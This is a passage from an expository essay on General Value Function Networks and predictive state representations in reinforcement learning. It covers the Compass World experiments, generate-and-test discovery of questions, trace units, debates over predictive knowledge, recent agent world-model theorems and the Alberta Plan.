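The Naive state is not quite sufficient, although the paper describes it that way. In *A Baseline of Discovery for General Value Function Networks under Partial Observability*, a 2018 workshop paper, Schlegel, White and White mention that one of the four walls has two colours. Suppose the agent is facing an adjacent wall and then turns towards the two-coloured one. The colour now ahead depends on the agent's position, which the five correct answers from before the turn do not give. The Terminating Horizon answers do, because they include the distance to the wall ahead. Missing information may explain part of the Naive network's poor result, but slow learning was probably the larger problem, since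 the network did learn eventually.

The Expert network adapts a design for Compass World from *Temporal Abstraction in Temporal-difference Networks* (Sutton, Rafols and Koop, 2005). For each colour, three units predict whether the agent would see it after one step forward, a left turn or a right turn. Another predicts whether going forward to the wall would lead to that colour, and two more predict the same after a left or right turn. These last two provide information about what lies to either side, which the Naive state lacks. The remaining three predict either what the one-step predictions would be after going forward to the wall, or what random movement would lead to.

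The paper and Schlegel's thesis both list 40 units for the Expert network, but nine for each of five colours makes 45. Both also give 45 in describing the discovery experiments, as does the 2018 workshop paper. If 45 is right, the Expert network had five more units than the Terminating Horizon network, which may account for a little of its lower error.

Schlegel and colleagues used the Forecast network to test whether discounted sums are better than predictions for an exact step. The network's targets were almost always 0 and only occasionally 1, and the researchers conclude that such targets gave the state too little guidance. But the targets also depended on the agent's random moves, whereas the GVFs predict what happens if the agent goes straight ahead. Either difference could explain the Forecast network's poor result.

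### Discovering questions by generate and test

If the choice of questions matters this much, an agent without a designer needs a way to find good ones, which is the discovery problem. Schlegel and colleagues tried a simple method in 2018, and the journal paper includes the same experiments. A generator proposes random GVFs, and an evaluator regularly removes the least useful. The evaluator measures usefulness by the weights that connect each GVF to the five final predictions. A GVF whose weights are all small contributes little to those predictions.

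The first experiment tested only the removal step. The network began with the 45 expert GVFs and 155 others whose cumulants were random noise. Over 12 million steps, the evaluator removed 10 per cent of the GVFs every million steps without replacing them. It removed the noise GVFs first, and the error rose only when few GVFs were left and it had to start removing the expert ones.

This test was easy because the noise averaged zero. The correct prediction was therefore always zero, and a unit that has learned to output zero adds nothing to any final prediction. A more realistic set of bad questions would include some that repeat one another or are only occasionally useful.

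In the second experiment, the network started with 100 random GVFs and replaced those it removed. The generator combined simple parts:

- the policy either repeated one action or chose at random;
- the cumulant was an observation, its opposite or another GVF's prediction;
- the continuation was zero, a constant, or a value that dropped to zero at some event.

Over 100 million steps and five runs, replacing questions led to much lower error than keeping the original random set. When the evaluator removed 20 per cent of them each time, the error came close to zero and was almost as low as with hand-designed questions.

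The search took many training steps. The network replaced 20 questions every million steps and went through about 2,000 random questions. (An appendix to the workshop paper puts the interval at two million steps, which would halve that number.) The Terminating Horizon network needed only a million steps in total, although it learned by Recurrent TD, while the discovery experiments used TD(λ), which takes less computation.

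Schlegel and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The generator doesn't take into account the questions already in the network, so it may propose near-copies. The evaluator measures only how much the final predictions use each GVF directly, so it may remove a GVF that serves as the cumulant of a useful one. The random replacement then becomes the cumulant, which changes the useful GVF's question. Unless the generator checks for cycles, a replacement could also create one, and the convergence theorem assumes there are none.

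Later researchers have applied similar searches to auxiliary tasks. In *State Construction in Reinforcement Learning*, Rafiee (2024) used generate and test to find auxiliary tasks for agents that had to reach a goal in simulated grids and a pinball game. These agents learned faster than agents with either no auxiliary tasks or a fixed random set, although the random set also helped. In *Task Oriented Slot Based Cumulant Discovery in General Value Functions*, Michalski, Nath and colleagues (2024) learned the cumulants by gradient descent on the agent's main reward-learning loss. A poor auxiliary task is less risky than a poor GVFN unit, because the agent's state does not have to be built from the task's output.

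### Limits and later work on memory

All the GVFN experiments tested prediction on small simulated problems, and no agent used a GVFN's state to choose actions and earn reward. People chose all the questions except in the discovery runs. The networks learned from each experience in order, without storing it for reuse, and Schlegel suggests that this may have limited the performance of both the GVFNs and the methods they were compared with.

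The journal paper presents its results as additional support for the predictive representation hypothesis. Schlegel is more cautious in the thesis, writing that the experiments provide some evidence for the hypothesis but do not explicitly test it, and that nobody has yet tested whether the results extend beyond these simple problems.

The weakness that GVFNs are meant to address also appeared when Rafiee compared recurrent networks on tasks modelled on animal learning. In one task, a signal like a tone is followed by a gap and then an event like a puff of air to the eye, which the network must predict. When the gap averaged 20 steps, LSTMs and GRUs did well only if *p* was at least 20. With the longest gaps, they failed even when *p* was longer than the gap. LSTMs trained with real-time recurrent learning instead of truncated training did well at all gap lengths. Adding inputs that kept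 a trace of earlier signals also made the networks less sensitive to *p*. Rafiee did not include GVFNs in the comparison.

In *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, White, Bowling and White (2024) tried to reduce the computation that real-time recurrent learning requires. Two of them, Adam White and Martha White, had also worked on GVFNs. The method requires so much computation in an ordinary recurrent network because every unit's next value can depend on every other unit. In a layer of recurrent trace units, each unit's memory depends only on its own previous value and the new input, so the network can carry its gradients forward with little computation and needs no truncation length. Elelimy and colleagues report that these units outperformed other recurrent designs in several partially observable environments and required much less computation.

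They did not compare trace units with GVFNs either. But their method weakens the practical case for GVFNs, whose clearest advantage in the experiments was working with a short truncation length. Where trace units are sufficient, a GVFN would need to offer some other benefit, such as better generalisation. A designer could also combine the two ideas by training trace units to answer GVF questions.

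## Predictive knowledge and the Alberta view of agents

Trace units can remember without predicting anything, so a designer needs some further reason to fill an agent's memory with predictions. Researchers in Alberta have made three claims about prediction that are easy to confuse:

- What an agent knows about the world can take the form of predictions about its own experience, a proposal known as predictive knowledge.
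- An agent's state must contain the information that its predictions depend on.
- The units of that state should themselves be predictions, as they are in a GVFN.

An agent can express its knowledge as predictions without building its state from them. Horde did this, using a state supplied by its designers. An LSTM that forecasts well has the necessary information in its state, although nobody has specified what each unit should predict.

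### Predictions as knowledge

On the predictive account, a robot knows that there is a wall on its left because it predicts that its bump sensor would soon fire if it turned left and drove forward. It can check the prediction by making those movements, and nobody has to label the wall for it. Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, describe this freedom from labels as a central feature of the approach. The agent describes everything, from its next sensor reading to abstract concepts, in terms of sensation, behaviour and time.

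The idea is older than GVFs. Schlegel and colleagues trace it to work by Cunningham in 1972, Becker in 1973 and Drescher in 1991, who hypothesised that agents would build their understanding of the world from interaction instead of human engineering. In *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton supports the idea by arguing that experience is the agent's only access to the world and that, apart from reward, experience has meaning only through its relationship to other experience. In a 2019 talk, summarised in insideHPC's *Toward a General AI-Agent Architecture*, he spoke of representing "a broad range of human knowledge in an empirical form". A robot's knowledge that there is a wall on its left is easy to express as predictions of its own sensor readings, but it is much harder to say which readings it would have to predict to know what the moon is made of.

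Kearney and Pilarski support the project but argue that its researchers have not worked out when a prediction counts as knowledge. They say the Horde paper and Adam White's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Developing a Predictive Approach to Knowledge*, suggest that predictions have a special status without setting out the conditions for it.

Kearney and Pilarski start from the traditional view that knowledge requires justification, truth and belief. Someone convinced that the moon is made of cheese has a belief that isn't true, while someone who correctly guesses the way to a café lacks justification. Kearney and Pilarski leave belief aside. They treat a GVF's prediction as true to the extent that it matches the discounted sum the agent later observes, and then consider whether a good record of such matches could also justify the prediction.

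Kearney and Pilarski conclude that it could not, using a case from philosopher Alvin Goldman. A driver passes through countryside full of fake barn fronts, happens to look at the one real barn, and correctly believes that it is a barn. The driver's eyesight can tell barns from other things in most places but not here, so its reliability depends on which places we count. GVFs have the same problem. A GVF that outputs random numbers may be exactly right at a single step, and a longer test still requires someone to choose the situations in which to measure the error. Testing every possible state is infeasible, and they argue that nothing in the world makes one set of states the right one to use.

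They illustrate the problem with data from a person controlling a robotic arm. Two learners predicted the angle of the elbow motor with a continuation of 0.99, or about 2.5 seconds. They used the same learning rule and settings and differed only in how they turned observations into a state. One learner's output rose before the angle rose and fell before it fell. The other's followed the angle as it changed, yet it had the lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial, so judging the two by accuracy would favor the learner that did not anticipate the changes.

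A defender of predictive knowledge could reply that the test was badly chosen, because it includes periods when the elbow holds still for a few seconds. During those periods, the discounted sum is close to a fixed multiple of the current angle, so a rescaled copy of the angle is almost correct. Measuring the error only around changes in the angle would favour the learner that anticipates them. But someone would have to decide that those moments are the ones that matter, and Kearney and Pilarski began with that difficulty.

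The decision is easier when the agent needs the prediction for a particular purpose. A GVFN unit that only copied a current sensor reading would add nothing to the agent's memory, even if its error were very low. In the discovery experiment, the evaluator removed the noise GVFs for a similar reason, even though their predictions could be exactly right.

Kearney and Pilarski also distinguish accuracy from usefulness, but they do not offer a finished test of usefulness or justification. They suggest that researchers look at signals from inside the learning process. The problem matters in practice because an agent that chose its own predictions would need some way to recognise a bad one. So far, engineers have chosen the predictions by hand, even in working systems for bionic limbs and laser welding.

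### Objective and subjective state

The two learners in the arm experiment had the same question and the same data, so the difference between them came from the state. Schlegel and colleagues distinguish two approaches to building a state. In objective-state approaches, the designer assumes a true set of hidden states, defined in human terms, and the agent uses observations to work out which one it is in. In robot localisation, for example, an expert usually has to supply models of the robot's movement and sensors. This works well when people understand the system, but if the hidden states are unknown, the method may be unusable or start from a wrong description.

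Subjective-state approaches, such as recurrent networks, PSRs and GVFNs, build the agent's state only from its stream of observations and actions. The agent does not have to identify the true hidden state, even if there is one, and its own state may be much simpler. In this agent-centred view, the agent's experience, rather than a designer's description of the world, defines its state and knowledge.

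A PSR's state has to support predictions about every possible future outcome. Schlegel and colleagues require only that the agent's subjective state be sufficient for a limited set of targets, so an agent in a large world doesn't have to keep track of things its targets don't depend on.

The saving is smaller than it first appears, because the agent also has to compute its next state from the current one. Schlegel and colleagues accounted for this in an earlier version of their paper by requiring the state to be sufficient for the target at the current step and every later one. The journal version's formula covers only the current target. The Naive network's five answers satisfy that formula when they are correct, but because of the two-coloured wall they may not be enough to compute the next five. An agent with few targets may therefore still need to remember much more than the targets themselves.

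### What good performance requires of memory

In 2026, two researchers published theorems about what a capable agent must know. Both build on a 2025 result by Richens and colleagues, who showed how to recover a model of the world from an agent's choices if the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random.

The method is to offer the agent bets. The agent must try an action *n* times in a certain state, but first it must commit to a prediction that a given outcome will follow either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. A capable agent will usually pick the more likely option. An observer can repeat the offer with different values of *k* to find where the agent's choice changes. If it changes near *k* = 30 when *n* is 100, the outcome's probability must be about 0.3.

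Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random and to partially observable worlds. The theorem for random choice, which still assumes full observation, applies to a finite world with fixed transition probabilities in which the agent can get from any state to any other. For every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable, with δ below one half. If the true probability is P, the estimate is then wrong by at most

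√(2P(1 − P)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

With δ = 0.1, P = 0.5 and 1,000 attempts, the error is at most about 0.022. The requirement on the agent is demanding because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with goal length. Cifuentes also proves a version that needs far fewer goals, although their number still grows exponentially.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires an agent to perform well only on average, as measured by regret, the fraction of the best achievable success rate that the agent fails to reach. Nayebi explains that the method above fails under partial observability because several hidden states may produce the same observation, and the agent's bets then reflect a mixture of them. The theorems for this case therefore concern the agent's memory. The agent bets on whether tests like those of a PSR will succeed,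 using a separate output that does not affect the world.

An example with invented numbers shows why low regret requires memory. A robot in a large room may have arrived at its current observation by either of two equally common histories. Driving forward three times will set off the bump sensor with probability 0.9 after one history, but only 0.1 after the other, because the wall is further away. If the robot's memory is the same after both histories, it must bet on the bump in the same way after both, or choose its bet at random with the same probabilities. It will then win half its bets on average, when it could have won 90 per cent, so its regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. A robot with lower regret must have a memory that differs between the two histories.

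Such results support the claim that a state must contain the information the agent's predictions depend on, but they give no reason to make the units of the state predictions. The robot could tell the two histories apart by storing its position on a map, the number of moves since it last touched a wall, or a prediction of the number of moves until the next bump. Nayebi shows that, under some further assumptions, any two agents whose regret approaches zero must draw the same distinctions, but only up to an invertible recoding of their memories. Such a recoding could turn a GVFN's predictions into numbers that are not individually predictions of anything, and with matching changes to the rest of the network, the agent would behave exactly as before.

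The conclusions also depend on which tasks the agent must do well. In these theorems, good performance includes winning bets about the future, so an agent that meets the conditions is by definition good at prediction. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. In the fully observed case, an agent whose goals involve only a single attempt does not need an accurate model of the world. These limits are consistent with Schlegel and colleagues' decision to require a state sufficient only for chosen targets.

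The argument for making the units predictions has to rest on how this helps learning, which the theorems do not address because they describe agents that already perform well. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the constraint leaves the network fewer possible states to search through and may keep it from fitting its state too closely to its data. They cite the office-floor experiment by Rafols and colleagues and two later studies in support. In 2013, Schaul and Ring found that a set of GVFs made a better state for earning reward than a set of PSR predictions. In 2016, Sun and colleagues found that models of dynamical systems converged much faster when their states had to be predictions. The models in both later studies learned offline, so the results only indirectly support a network that has to learn its predictions while using them as memory.

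### The Alberta Plan

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022), which Martha White did not co-author, sets out a research programme for the following five to ten years. It aims to understand and create long-lived agents that learn to predict and control their sensory signals, above all reward, in a world vastly more complex than they are. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski acknowledge that every powerful technology can be abused, but they are convinced that more far-sighted and complex intelligence will be good for the world overall.

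The agent learns from ordinary experience (its observations, actions and rewards), without special training sets or access to the inner structure of the world. It has no separate training period, so any learning or planning it does happens at every time step. Computing power grows but is never unlimited, so the Alberta Plan favours methods that improve with more of it. The plan gives low priority to human insight into particular problems, on the view that such insight does not scale in the same way.

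The basic agent has four parts:

- Perception updates the state from each new observation.
- Reactive policies choose actions.
- Value functions evaluate how well things are going.
- A transition model predicts the next state and reward, so that the agent can plan.

The other three parts all work from the state that perception produces. The transition model, for example, learns from states, actions and rewards without using the observations. If perception represents two different situations as the same state, planning cannot distinguish them. Yet Sutton and colleagues describe perception as perhaps the least understood of the four. Their examples of working methods are ones that people designed, such as giving an Atari-playing agent the last four frames of the game. They write that how an agent should learn its own perception is an open research question.

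The third of the plan's twelve steps addresses this question by calling for agents that continually learn GVF predictions, first from features that people supply and then from features the agents find themselves, including traces of older signals. Ideally, the learning would be off-policy and run in real time on recurrent networks that do limited processing per observation. GVFNs match this description closely. They build their state from experience, learn off-policy, and in the best cases need only a one-step gradient. However, the plan does not specify that the units of the state should be predictions, and a network of trace units could fill the same role.

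The GVFN experiments differ most from the Alberta Plan in that people chose the questions in nearly all of them. The choice of eight time scales for each wall colour, for example, relies on the kind of human insight the plan is meant to do without. The plan's first step would even have an algorithm set the learning rates instead of an expert, whereas Schlegel and colleagues tried a range of rates for each network and reported the best. The plan also emphasises worlds that change over time, while the rules of Compass World and the two forecasting series stayed the same throughout. The discovery experiment is closer to the plan, whose second step also calls for an agent that generates new features, tests them and replaces the weakest.

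The eleventh step, an architecture called Oak, would let the agent choose its own questions. The agent ranks the features of its state and, for each of the highest-ranked features, creates a subtask of reaching a situation where that feature is high while still taking account of reward. Solving the subtask produces an option, which is a policy with a rule for when to stop. The agent then learns to predict the state in which the option will end and the reward it will collect on the way, and uses these predictions to plan.

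A GVFN starts with questions and builds its state from the answers, whereas Oak starts with the features of the state and uses them to determine the questions. Oak also evaluates its predictions by how useful they are. If the model of an option never proves useful in planning, the agent eventually deletes it, together with the option and the subtask, and tries a different feature. This would address part of Kearney and Pilarski's concern, because the agent would eventually delete a prediction that was accurate but useless. Sutton and colleagues give no experimental results for Oak, and they say that the plan's last steps are less concrete than the others and will probably change a lot.

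### Martha White on the purpose of agents

White has also described more practical aims. According to *The Future of AI and Reinforcement Learning* (2022), from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), she sees AI as supporting people and collaborating with them. Ideally, people would make the important higher-level decisions, while the AI handled lower-level ones and made sense of complex information. White argues that this is why reinforcement learning is the future of AI.

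White's applied work follows this direction. Martha White, Adam White and Alden Christianson founded RL Core Technologies, which is using reinforcement learning to make a water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, more efficient. Amii's research profile, *Martha White*, describes White's focus as autonomous agents that can predict, learn and adapt as conditions change in industrial settings.
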